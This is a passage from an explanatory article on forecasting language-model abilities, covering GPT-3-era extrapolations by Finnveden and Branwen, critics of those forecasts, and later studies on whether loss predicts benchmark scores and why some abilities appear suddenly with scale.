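One of the inventors of the broken scaling law objected that s-curves don't extrapolate accurately and suggested fitting that law instead. Finnveden replied that his data points seemed too noisy to extend a line from the last few.

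In 2020 he overestimated the compute needed for near-maximum scores, which he thought were at least three orders of magnitude away. GPT-4 exceeded 95% on two of the four tests with an estimated 1.8 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3. He estimated from the 2023 graph of GPT-3 and PaLM that an average score of 90% of the maximum was about one order of magnitude away and 95% about three.

The parameter forecast was further off. GPT-4's estimated compute could train a dense model with 10<sup>15</sup> parameters on only 3.3 billion tokens, about a hundredth of what GPT-3 trained on. At DeepMind's recommended 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute could train a model with about 410 billion parameters on 8.2 trillion tokens. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, but the model clearly did not need 10<sup>15</sup> parameters to reach its scores on ARC and HellaSwag.

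### Where the tests stand now

By 2023 Finnveden was calling the four tests almost saturated, meaning that models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could measure little further improvement. Developers have since moved to harder tests.

Branwen's forecast for WinoGrande was right about the direction of progress. PaLM came within nine points of the human score, and GPT-4 within seven. But he had associated solving the test with a model of 10 trillion parameters, and PaLM got most of the way to the human score with about a twentieth of that.

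Fine-tuning, as well as size, could improve performance on such questions. WinoGrande is a larger and harder version of the Winograd Schema Challenge. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), a survey of attempts at the original, describes how researchers moved from small networks built for the task to BERT, and then to the larger T5 and GPT-3. Most of these approaches fine-tuned a language model on similar questions, often from several datasets. Before GPT-3 appeared, a fine-tuned model had already reached 84.6% on WinoGrande, about what PaLM scored two years later without fine-tuning. The survey also notes that question and answer format can affect performance, so scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. For example, GPT-3's few-shot score came from prompts with up to 50 worked examples, while PaLM and GPT-4 had five.

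### Comparisons with the brain

Many people compared GPT-3's parameters with the brain's synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Learning can change the strength of a synapse, much as training changes the value of a parameter. Finnveden marked the human brain on his graph at about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, roughly 1,100 times GPT-3's parameter count and 45 times the 4.398 trillion in Hinton's joke.

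A second mark on the graph came from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, who was drafting a long report on when transformative AI might arrive. She started from the number of operations the brain performs per second, rather than its number of synapses, and multiplied by ten because artificial networks will plausibly be less efficient. She then converted the result into a number of parameters using the ratio between a network's size and the number of operations it needs to process about a second's worth of data.

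Cotra's 80% range ran from 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> parameters, less than twice GPT-3's size, to 10<sup>18</sup>, more than three million times the lower bound.

The middle of Cotra's range fell close to where Finnveden's curves approached their maximum. This match is weak evidence that both estimates were about right, though some readers found it persuasive because Cotra's came from the brain and Finnveden's from test scores. Cotra's range covers six and a half orders of magnitude, so an unrelated estimate could easily have landed inside it. Finnveden's number also came from Kaplan's laws, and DeepMind's law changed it two years later.

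Cotra's model considered the training examples a network needs as well as its parameter count. The computation needed for each example depends on what she called the effective horizon length, which is how much data it takes to tell whether a small change to the network has made it better or worse. For predicting text, this can be a single token, which a person reads in about a quarter of a second. A task such as learning how to learn might need 100,000 times as much data per example. Two models with the same number of parameters could therefore need very different amounts of training, even if the comparison with the brain were exact. Finnveden used horizon length to interpret his results, but he was unsure whether it was a coherent quantity.

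The brain comparison hasn't been tested directly, because no one has trained a dense language model with 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters. Later models have scored high on GPT-3's benchmarks with fewer parameters than that, but some other human ability might still require that many.

### Human-level prediction at 2.2 million times the compute

Branwen tried another approach, which was to ask how much compute a model would need to predict text as well as a person. His answer, in a note to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, is 2.2 million times GPT-3's. He starts from the compute law for the GPT-3 family, which gives GPT-3 a loss of 1.73 nats. He then assumes that GPT-3's loss is twice a human's, so that human level is about 0.86, and solves

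2.57 × (3,640 × x)<sup>−0.048</sup> = 0.86

where 3,640 is GPT-3's compute in petaflop/s-days and x is the multiple needed.

The factor of two is a guess from patchy evidence. Branwen found no human scores for two of the four text collections he considered. For a third, the human figure was an extrapolation, and OpenAI had left the collection out of GPT-3's evaluation because much of it was in the training data. For the fourth, LAMBADA, he had OpenAI's unsourced claim that human perplexity was between 1 and 2.

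The result is extremely sensitive to this guess because the exponent is so small. If GPT-3's loss were 1.5 times a human's, x would be about 4,700. If it were three times a human's, x would be almost 9 billion.

The same essay also suggests a human score of about 0.7 bits per character. On ordinary web text, a GPT token averages about 4.4 characters, so GPT-3's 1.73 nats (2.5 bits) per token is about 0.57 bits per character, which is already lower than the human score. The two scores come from different texts, so this doesn't prove that GPT-3 predicts better than people do, but it makes it hard to defend the claim that people predict twice as well as GPT-3.

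The equation also has no term for irreducible loss, so it implies that enough compute would bring the loss down to 0.86 nats. That is impossible if the lowest achievable loss on that text is higher.

Branwen seems to have mixed units when he writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. The first number is the base-2 logarithm of a perplexity of 10, so it is in bits, while the second is in nats. In nats, a perplexity of 10 is a loss of 2.30, close to the 2.2 that Finnveden gives for a GPT-3 model of GPT-2's size, so the real drop was about 25%. Branwen also asked, without claiming to know, what abilities a model would gain from a further drop of about 30%, achieved with 1,000 times more compute. He presented this drop as smaller than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but with the units corrected it is slightly larger.

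He also estimated when 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute might be available. If the compute of the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, as it had in the 2010s, that would happen in 2027. If developers instead waited for the cost to fall to $1 billion, it would happen in 2038. He himself called the extrapolation irresponsible and noted that most people expected the 3.4-month trend to break, which it did. GPT-4 came out 34 months after GPT-3, enough time for ten doublings, or a 1,000-fold increase, but Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute implies only six doublings.

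In 2020 Branwen wrote that it would be useful to head to trillions of parameters, but by 2022 he had changed his mind. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* predicted that, because of DeepMind's new scaling law, dense transformers would not exceed PaLM's parameter count. Branwen still expected models to improve, through more training at about PaLM's size.

Branwen later graded some of the follow-up's other forecasts, none of which came from a fitted curve. He had expected large companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. He calls this his most important wrong prediction, since the success of ChatGPT led them to do the opposite. He says he was largely right that neural networks would take over the analysis of tables of data. He also expected larger image models to stop being fooled by images altered for that purpose, and he lists this forecast as unproven.

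### The sceptics of 2020

The best-known early criticism came from the blogger nostalgebraist, who published "GPT-3: a disappointing paper" in May 2020, the month GPT-3 appeared. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, that was the consensus at the time. Nostalgebraist argued that GPT-3 was just a larger GPT-2, with no fundamental advance, and that its few-shot results were not very impressive.

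The published scores supported that view. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tests, GPT-3 scored 71.8% few-shot, while the best fine-tuned model scored 89.0%. On QuAC, which asks conversational questions about a passage, GPT-3 scored 44.3 and the best fine-tuned model scored 74.4. The best fine-tuned models were also many times smaller than GPT-3.

The post was mainly a judgement of the paper, so later models can't refute it as they could a forecast. But it underrated the value of few-shot prompting. By 2022, PaLM had matched the fine-tuned WinoGrande record of 2020 with only five examples in the prompt, and prompting had become a normal way to use a language model. Branwen had a different complaint about the benchmarks. He thought they understated what GPT-3 could do because poor prompts and the way it splits text into tokens had lowered its scores.

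In August 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a harsher assessment in MIT Technology Review. They had given GPT-3 short everyday situations to continue, and many of its continuations made no sense. In one situation, someone added a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drank it, and GPT-3 wrote that the person died. They concluded that GPT-3 writes fluently without understanding what it writes about, and that more data would make such models more fluent but not trustworthy.

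*The Scaling Hypothesis* replies to tests of this kind that a sample of a model's text can show the presence of knowledge but not its absence, because a model may fail with one prompt and succeed with another. This is a fair point about what GPT-3 could do at its best. It is less helpful to someone who has to rely on the model's first answer, and Marcus and Davis were writing about reliability.

Marcus and Davis's warning about trust has held up better than their doubts about common sense. Larger and better-trained models scored much higher on WinoGrande and HellaSwag, which test the kind of common-sense questions that were difficult for GPT-3. Marcus and Davis themselves co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. But language models still state falsehoods fluently.

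A third criticism, of extrapolation itself, came from a language researcher who described himself as leaning towards scepticism about scaling. He replied at length to *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, and his arguments don't depend on whether GPT-3 was good or bad.

He argued that matching the human score on a benchmark is much easier than matching humans. The questions are ambiguous, with no real task to settle which reading matters, so the people who label them often disagree, and this lowers the human score. A model can match that score by picking any plausible answer, even if it misses the details that lead a person to choose one reading over another. Above a certain point, the benchmark can no longer separate good models from better ones. He noted that T5, a fine-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, already scored about as well as people on SuperGLUE and had not transformed anything.

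He had a similar worry about ANLI, a test made up of questions that had fooled earlier models. A true test of GPT-3 would have people search for new questions that fooled GPT-3 in particular, and the small improvement that Finnveden saw at the end of the curve might then disappear.

The researcher also doubted that much could be inferred about jobs from benchmark scores. A journalist has to decide what is news, whom to ask and which sources to trust, and answer for the result. A customer-service worker has to operate several badly designed computer systems. If a company rebuilt those systems so that a model could use them, it could often let customers use them directly.

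Finnveden granted that beating people on every question anyone could devise would be much harder than his curves implied, but he thought this was the wrong standard because people and models have different strengths. By the time a model is as good as people at everything, it will be far better than them at most things. He gave the example of chess, where computers beat the best players in the 1990s but people working with a computer could still do better than the computer alone. Requiring computers to be better in every situation would have delayed the date of their victory by at least 20 years. He also thought an error rate of 0.1% to 1% was acceptable in many jobs.

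The researcher was right about the benchmarks. Four of Finnveden's tests were almost saturated within three years, and at that point a correct extrapolation of their scores was almost no help in predicting how the next model would differ. The disagreement about jobs is harder to settle, because Finnveden's forecast allowed years for companies to put such models to use.

### The rumour of 100 trillion parameters

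The most widely repeated projection was a secondhand report, not an extrapolation. In an August 2021 WIRED article, Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the AI chip company Cerebras, said that from talking to OpenAI, he understood GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters and would not be ready for several years. Feldman did not work for OpenAI, and his company sells hardware for training very large models. The number spread anyway, and it was the source of the pictures that circulated on social media before GPT-4's release.

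Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, contradicted the number soon afterwards. Attendees of an online question-and-answer session in September 2021 reported that he said GPT-4 would not be much larger than GPT-3 but would use more compute. In January 2023 an interviewer asked him about the picture comparing the two models, and he flatly rejected it. OpenAI released GPT-4 two months later without giving a parameter count, so Altman's denials are the closest to an official answer.

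The number was also implausible under either team's scaling law. By Kaplan's joint law, a dense model with 100 trillion parameters would need 34 trillion tokens and 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP of training compute, about 1,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would need 2,000 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, about 60,000 times that estimate. With GPT-4's estimated compute, the model could have trained on only 33 billion tokens, a ninth of the text used for GPT-3. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, could have a larger total for the same compute, but the pictures compared the number directly with GPT-3's 175 billion as if the two measured the same thing.

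## Does a lower loss predict better performance on tasks?

Finnveden plotted GPT-3's test scores against loss instead of model size, an early example of a two-step method that developers now often use. They first use a scaling law to predict a planned model's loss from its size, training text and compute. They then convert that loss into a test score, using a curve fitted to the losses and scores of smaller models. Forecasts of loss have a decent record one or two orders of magnitude ahead, so most of the uncertainty is in the conversion from loss to test score.

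Loss is an average over every token in a text, and most of those tokens have little to do with any particular test. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on arithmetic, and a larger model raises the probability of the right token in those places from 0.1 to 0.9. Its loss on those tokens falls from 2.30 to 0.11 nats, but its average loss falls by only 0.002 nats. Hoffmann's formula gives a fall of 0.04 nats, about 18 times as large, for a model with 25 times as many parameters trained on GPT-3's text. A loss curve would therefore hardly show that the model had learned arithmetic. The average could also fall by 0.04 nats because a model got better at names, punctuation and stock phrases, with no change in its arithmetic.

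A scaling law for loss doesn't establish whether task scores follow loss closely enough to be forecast from it, so researchers have to test this with experiments.

### Averages and single tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested the two-step method on 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the models on three text datasets, C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb, using 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They then measured each model's loss on a held-out part of C4 and its error rate on 46 tests.

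For the conversion they used the formula

error = ε − k × e<sup>−γL</sup>

L is the loss, ε is an upper limit that should be close to the error rate from guessing, and k and γ are constants fitted to the data. In a made-up example, guessing gets 75% of the questions wrong, one small model gets 60% wrong with a loss of 3.0 nats, and another gets 50% wrong with a loss of 2.5. The margin over guessing grows from 15 percentage points to 25, so each further drop of 0.5 nats should multiply it by 1.67.

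| Loss (nats) | Margin over guessing (points) | Predicted error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 15 | 60 |
| 2.5 | 25 | 50 |
| 2.0 | 42 | 33 |
| 1.5 | 69 | 6 |
| 1.4 | 77 | −2 |

The last row is impossible, so this curve must bend before the loss reaches 1.4 nats. Small mistakes in the forecast loss matter much less. If the forecast of 2.0 nats is off by 0.7%, the predicted error changes by about 0.6 points.

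When Gadre and colleagues predicted the loss of two larger models trained on RedPajama, their error was 0.7%. One model had 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens, and the other had 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens. Training the 1.4-billion-parameter model took 300 times more compute than all the runs used for the forecast combined.

Their headline forecast of test performance is an average over the 17 of 46 tests on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored ten points or more above chance. The table shows how far their forecasts for the 6.9-billion-parameter models were from the measured error rates, as a percentage of those rates.

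| Training text | MMLU | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tests | Average of 46 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 2.8 | 16.8 | 79.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| RedPajama | 0.1 | 8.4 | 25.7 | 0.05 | 2.1 |
| RefinedWeb | 0.8 | 1.9 | 82.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

The forecast averages are within 3% of the actual ones in every case, but the forecasts for HellaSwag are off by between a quarter and four-fifths. MMLU looks easy to predict, but its absence from the 17 tests implies that the smaller models all scored within ten points of chance on it. Scores like these are easy to forecast if they stay at the same level.

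Averaging helps partly because errors cancel. If the forecasts for 17 tests were each off by about 4 points, independently of one another, the forecast for their average would be off by about 1 point. However, a developer cannot tell from the average which tasks the model will be good at.

The 0.05% error in the RedPajama row is also partly luck. The same method missed by 2.9% on RefinedWeb and by 3.6% for the model trained on 900 billion tokens. The method also depended heavily on a single run, a model with 1.4 billion parameters that Gadre and colleagues used to fit the conversion but had not needed for the loss forecast. Without that run, the error for the 6.9-billion-parameter model on RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. The score forecast therefore needed a much larger model than the loss forecast did, and it extended to only about 20 times the compute used to make it.

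### The forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasts over a much greater range. The company predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It fitted a power law in compute, with a floor, to those smaller runs and made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that training. It measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data.

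OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, which asks a model to write short Python programs. This time the smaller models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The formula was

average of −ln(pass rate) = α × C<sup>−k</sup>

where C is training compute, α and k are fitted constants, and the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. The formula goes straight from compute to pass rate, without using the loss. It is evidence that test performance can be predictable, but it does not test the conversion from loss to score.

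The forecast also left out the test's hardest problems. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, and measuring a very low one takes a huge number of attempts. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, given many attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest and sorted the rest into six levels of difficulty based on how well smaller models did. The published graph shows the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI reports that the forecasts for four of the other groups were almost as accurate, but that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

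An average of logarithms also differs from an ordinary average score. A model that solves one problem in 90% of its attempts and another in 10% has the same average logarithm as a model that solves both in 30%, but its ordinary average is 50% rather than 30%. A correct forecast of the average logarithm therefore leaves some uncertainty about the ordinary score.

OpenAI's graphs show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's undisclosed total, so nobody outside the company can use them to relate pass rates to parameter count.

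Meta published more detail about its method when it forecast the performance of Llama 3, a family of models whose largest is a dense model with 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a two-step forecast for ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Meta's researchers measured the loss on the correct answers to the test questions rather than on general text. This avoids averaging over many unrelated tokens.

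The researchers first trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets of up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and fitted a line relating compute to the loss on correct answers. They then fitted an S-curve relating that loss to accuracy. Together, the two fits gave a forecast that only slightly underestimated the largest model's score.

The paper describes this as an extrapolation over four orders of magnitude. That is about right for the loss, since the largest model used 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or 3,800 times as much as the largest of the small runs. But for the s-curve, the researchers added models from the older Llama 2 family, which were trained with much more compute than the small runs. The largest of those had 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, so the step from loss to accuracy extrapolated over only about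 a 45-fold increase in compute. Meta could do this because it already had large models with known scores, and because Llama 2 happened to lie on much the same curve despite its different training text and tokenizer. The paper shows the forecast for this one test only.

### A close fit on 18 tests out of 46

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho checked whether test scores usually follow loss, as these successes might suggest. They reanalysed the results that Gadre's team had published, looking at each of the 46 tests separately. For each test, they transformed the loss, for instance by exponentiating it as in Gadre's formula, and checked whether performance plotted against it formed a straight line.

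A lower loss closely predicted better performance on 18 of 46 tests, or 39%. The researchers sorted the other 28 by the shape of the graph. On some tests, scores got worse as the loss fell. On others, they went up and down, were too noisy to fit, or showed no trend. The last group followed an s-curve with a sudden rise. The researchers give no numerical threshold for a close fit, so another team might classify a few tests differently.

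The 39% figure applies to Gadre's models and tests, and it could be quite different for others. The largest of Gadre's models had 6.9 billion parameters. A test that is too hard for all of them will show no trend, even if larger models would score higher. Someone who has only the small models can't tell from the flat graph whether scores will rise. The result is consistent with Gadre and colleagues' report that single tests were much harder to predict than averages.

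Lourie and colleagues also found that the curve can depend on the text used to measure the loss. They compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama.

| Test | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on code in 100 programming languages |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Both sets of models follow the same curve | C4 models seem much better at a given loss |
| CoQA, questions in conversation | RedPajama models seem better at a given loss | C4 models seem better at a given loss |

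The models and their test scores are the same in both columns. A likely explanation is that models trained on C4 see little code and predict it badly, so their loss on code is high even when they are good at answering questions about a conversation. In a related result, Gadre and colleagues found that their forecasts of the loss often failed when they tested C4-trained models on code.

Changing the details of the test can have as large an effect. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten tests given both to the models in Gadre's study and to a separate set of models called DataDecide, using the same text to measure the loss. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose and fell irregularly in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in DataDecide's. The two projects had built their models somewhat differently, and they used different prompts and different numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, DataDecide's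 models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range, while Gadre's models covered a wider range and did show one. On MMLU, both sets of models improved, but along curves of different shape.

One test, SIQA, had to be left out of the comparison because the software that Gadre's team used for at least some experiments had a faulty answer key. Errors like this are hard to guard against in published data.

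### How wrong answers disturb the score

Multiple-choice tests have a further difficulty. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced it through the scoring procedure in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), using five families of models and twelve well-known tests. A tester usually looks up the probability that the model gives to each option and counts the most probable one as the model's answer, instead of asking the model to write an answer.

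The score therefore depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. The example below uses made-up probabilities for a question with four options and three models of increasing size. The probabilities are small because the model could also continue the text in many other ways.

| Model | Right option | Strongest wrong option | Each of the other two | Loss on right option | Right option's share of the four | Result |
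|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 3.91 | 50% | Correct |
| Medium | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 3.22 | 33% | Wrong |
| Large | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 2.53 | 50% | Correct |

The probability of the right option doubles at each step, so the loss on it falls by 0.69 nats each time, a trend that is easy to extrapolate. But the medium model gets the question wrong because the probability of one wrong option has risen even faster. This could happen if the question asks for a capital city and the model learns that the answer must be a city before it learns which one.

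Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much each stage of scoring reduces predictability. For every question, they calculated the correlation between the models' training compute and their scores. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right option. Only 40% did when the researchers divided that option's probability by the total probability of the available options. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The Brier score, which gives partial credit according to the probabilities, did not restore the correlation lost in the division.

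These fluctuations need not cancel over a whole test. Suppose a model gives the right option 40% of the probability on each of 100 questions. If it spreads the remaining 60% evenly over three wrong options, they get 20% each and the model scores 100%. If it puts the 60% on a single wrong option each time, it scores zero. The average probability of a wrong option is 20% in both cases, so a forecaster who knew even that average could not work out the score.

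Meta's forecast nevertheless worked on ARC Challenge, the same test. Its s-curve converts the loss on correct answers into accuracy without any information about the wrong ones. This can work if the models in a series divide their remaining probability among the wrong options in a similar way, because the fitted curve then already includes the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options both tend to rise as compute increases, but for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately, but leave open whether anyone can do that accurately.

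### Leaving out the loss

Researchers at Apple have replied to the claim that test scores are unreliable to forecast. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that much of the trouble comes from using two steps, because the errors of both add up. They predict accuracy directly from training compute:

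−ln Q = A / C<sup>α</sup>

Q is accuracy, and A and α are constants fitted for each test. On multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescale accuracy so that guessing scores zero. The formula gives an s-curve. If a model scores 50% and α is 0.2, an illustrative value, successive tenfold increases in compute raise the score to 65%, 76% and 84%. Models with a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of the compute of the 50% model score 33%, 18% and 6%.

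Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. To check the formula, they fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, at 20 tokens per parameter, and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. They also tried a broken scaling law with one break. The table gives the average errors, in percentage points, for some of the twelve tests.

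| Test | Direct power law | Broken law |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ, science questions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| WinoGrande | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| HumanEval | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| LAMBADA | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| HellaSwag | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| Average of all twelve | 2.0 | 2.5 |

An average error of two points is good enough for many purposes, and these are individual tests, which Gadre's method predicted badly. Each formula was more accurate on six of the twelve tests, so the results don't show which shape is right.

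The experiment shows that scores can be predictable when a developer keeps the recipe fixed and predicts less than one order of magnitude ahead. Lourie and colleagues mostly studied what happens when the recipe, the test or the text used to measure loss changes, so Krajewski's results don't contradict their findings. A projection from GPT-3 to Hinton's 4.398 trillion parameters also has to extend much further, because a model of that size trained on 20 tokens per parameter would use about 7,400 times GPT-3's compute.

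Krajewski and colleagues also give a version of their formula for models with different ratios of text to parameters. It replaces A / C<sup>α</sup> with A / N<sup>α</sup> + B / D<sup>β</sup>, which is Hoffmann's formula without the irreducible loss. Its average error on runs held back for testing was 1.8 points. As with loss, a forecast based on parameter count alone would leave out the B / D<sup>β</sup> term, which accounts for the amount of training text.

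### Forecasts without a fixed formula

If no single curve suits every test, a forecaster can train a neural network to recognise the different shapes, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* does. The network uses a model's accuracy during the first 20% of training, together with its loss on each of 256,000 tokens, to predict the model's accuracy for the rest of the run. Across 66 tests, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, a common kind of s-curve that converts average loss into accuracy.

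The comparison favored the logistic curves because the researchers gave them the true loss at each later point in training instead of a forecast. The whole 3.56 points therefore comes from converting loss into accuracy, and a better scaling law for loss would not reduce it.

The researchers also tried a version of the network that received the earlier accuracies but no losses. It achieved about 90% of the improvement over the logistic curves. Adding the losses on individual tokens supplied the remaining 10%, while adding the average loss brought no benefit. In this experiment, a model's earlier accuracies on a test predicted its later scores better than its average loss did, even when that loss was known exactly.

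The gain varied widely between tests. On HellaSwag, the average error fell from 4.0 points with the logistic curve to 0.5 with the network, but on WinoGrande it fell only from 1.7 to 1.5. When used to predict which of two models would finish with the higher score, the network was right 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves and 50% for random guessing.

These results suggest that simple formulas fail partly because their shape is too rigid, and that some of the irregularity in test scores is predictable. But the network had to be trained on 9,504 accuracy curves from 144 training runs. It also predicts only how a run that has already begun will continue, over at most five times the compute seen so far. Forecasting a model that nobody has started to train is a different task, and there are only eight final scores per test for the GPT-3 family.

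*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) examined how well loss predicts the ranking of finished models by test score. It covered 18 models from six families, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, all trained to reason through hard problems. The tests included competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming contests. A rank correlation of 1 means that ordering the models by loss gives the same order as their scores, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The average rank correlation for loss on ordinary web pages was only 0.36.

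They then gave each model worked solutions written by stronger models and recorded how well it predicted each token. One measure is how often the model's top prediction matches the solution, with rare tokens counting for more. The best single measure reached a correlation of 0.54 on tests not used to choose it, and a weighted combination of 80 measures reached 0.81. An earlier method that measures a form of loss on similar solutions reached only 0.33, so choosing relevant text was not enough by itself.

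The low figure for web-page loss partly reflects how varied the 18 models are. They differ in their original training text and in their post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a model that follows instructions or solves problems. Post-training can make a model much better at mathematics without making it better at predicting web pages. Gadre and colleagues did not study post-training. GPT-3's published scores came from models that had none, so a curve through those scores can't account for its effects.

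### When the conversion works

The method has worked best when forecasters predict an average over many tests or questions, for models from one family, on tests where the smaller models already score above chance. Most of the successful studies required the last condition. A small model had to score at least ten points above chance on each of Gadre's 17 tests, Krajewski's team fitted its curves only to runs at least five points above chance, and OpenAI needed every model to have solved each problem at least once. Forecasters can apply such a rule in advance because it uses only the small models' scores. However, they then have no forecast for tests that small models fail completely, including tests of [abilities that appear suddenly](#) in larger models.

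Comparing GPT-3 with Gopher shows why the models need to come from a single family. Hoffmann's formula gives Gopher a loss only about 0.01 nats below GPT-3's, yet Gopher scored 16 points higher on MMLU. A curve fitted to OpenAI's eight models would have predicted almost no improvement from so small a change in loss.

Even within one family of models, the trend holds only if the ratio of training text to parameters stays in a reasonable range. Gadre and colleagues found that their models with only five training tokens per parameter did not follow the trend, and GPT-3 had fewer than two.

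## Why do some abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Most of the successful forecasts of test scores left out tests on which small models score near chance. GPT-3's published results include several such tests. Brown and colleagues gave all eight models arithmetic problems and counted only exact answers as correct. They also asked the models to restore distorted words. One task put a random symbol between each pair of letters, another cycled the letters so that "inevitably" became "lyinevitab", and a third scrambled all but the first two and last two letters.

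The table gives few-shot scores as percentages. The last two rows show what a least-squares line of score against the logarithm of the parameter count would have predicted for the largest model.

| Parameters | 2-digit addition | 3-digit addition | 4-digit addition | Inserted symbols | Cycled letters | Anagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 9.3 | 4.8 |
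| 760 million | 3.5 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 2.2 | 10.7 | 7.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 4.2 | 14.5 | 9.9 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 6.6 | 16.7 | 12.6 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 11.0 | 21.9 | 18.9 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 | 0.40 | 27.3 | 27.7 | 25.6 |
| 175 billion | 100.0 | 80.4 | 25.5 | 67.2 | 37.9 | 39.7 |
| Line through first six | 18.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 18.6 | 34.9 | 30.9 |
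| Line through first seven | 53.9 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 31.7 | 38.0 | 35.4 |

On three-digit addition, someone with only the first six scores would have predicted 1.5% for a model that scored 80.4%. Adding the seventh score, from the 13-billion-parameter model, raises the forecast to 7.5%, which is lower than what that smaller model scored.

Most of the word tasks were much easier to forecast. The line through seven models misses GPT-3's score on cycled letters by 0.1 points and its score on anagrams by about four points. Only the scores on inserted symbols rose steeply. This rise was hard to predict from the first six scores, because the line through them puts inserted symbols well below anagrams, but GPT-3 did far better on inserted symbols. On another task, spelling reversed words forwards, every model scored below 0.5%.

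GPT-3 had not simply memorised the sums. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found 17 of them. The model's mistakes, such as failing to carry a 1, also suggest that it was trying to calculate. But the rise in accuracy may look more sudden than it was. OpenAI trained no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so three-digit addition could have improved steadily between those sizes.

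### Emergent abilities and their thresholds

Jason Wei and colleagues, at Google and other institutions, collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays near chance up to some threshold of scale, then rises well above chance. By this definition, nobody could have predicted the ability just by extrapolating from smaller models' scores.

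These are some of the thresholds they list:

| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| MMLU, all 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| MMLU, 26 subjects | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
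| MMLU, 30 subjects | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Gaining from written-out reasoning on maths problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Gaining from written-out steps in 8-digit addition, after fine-tuning | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> |

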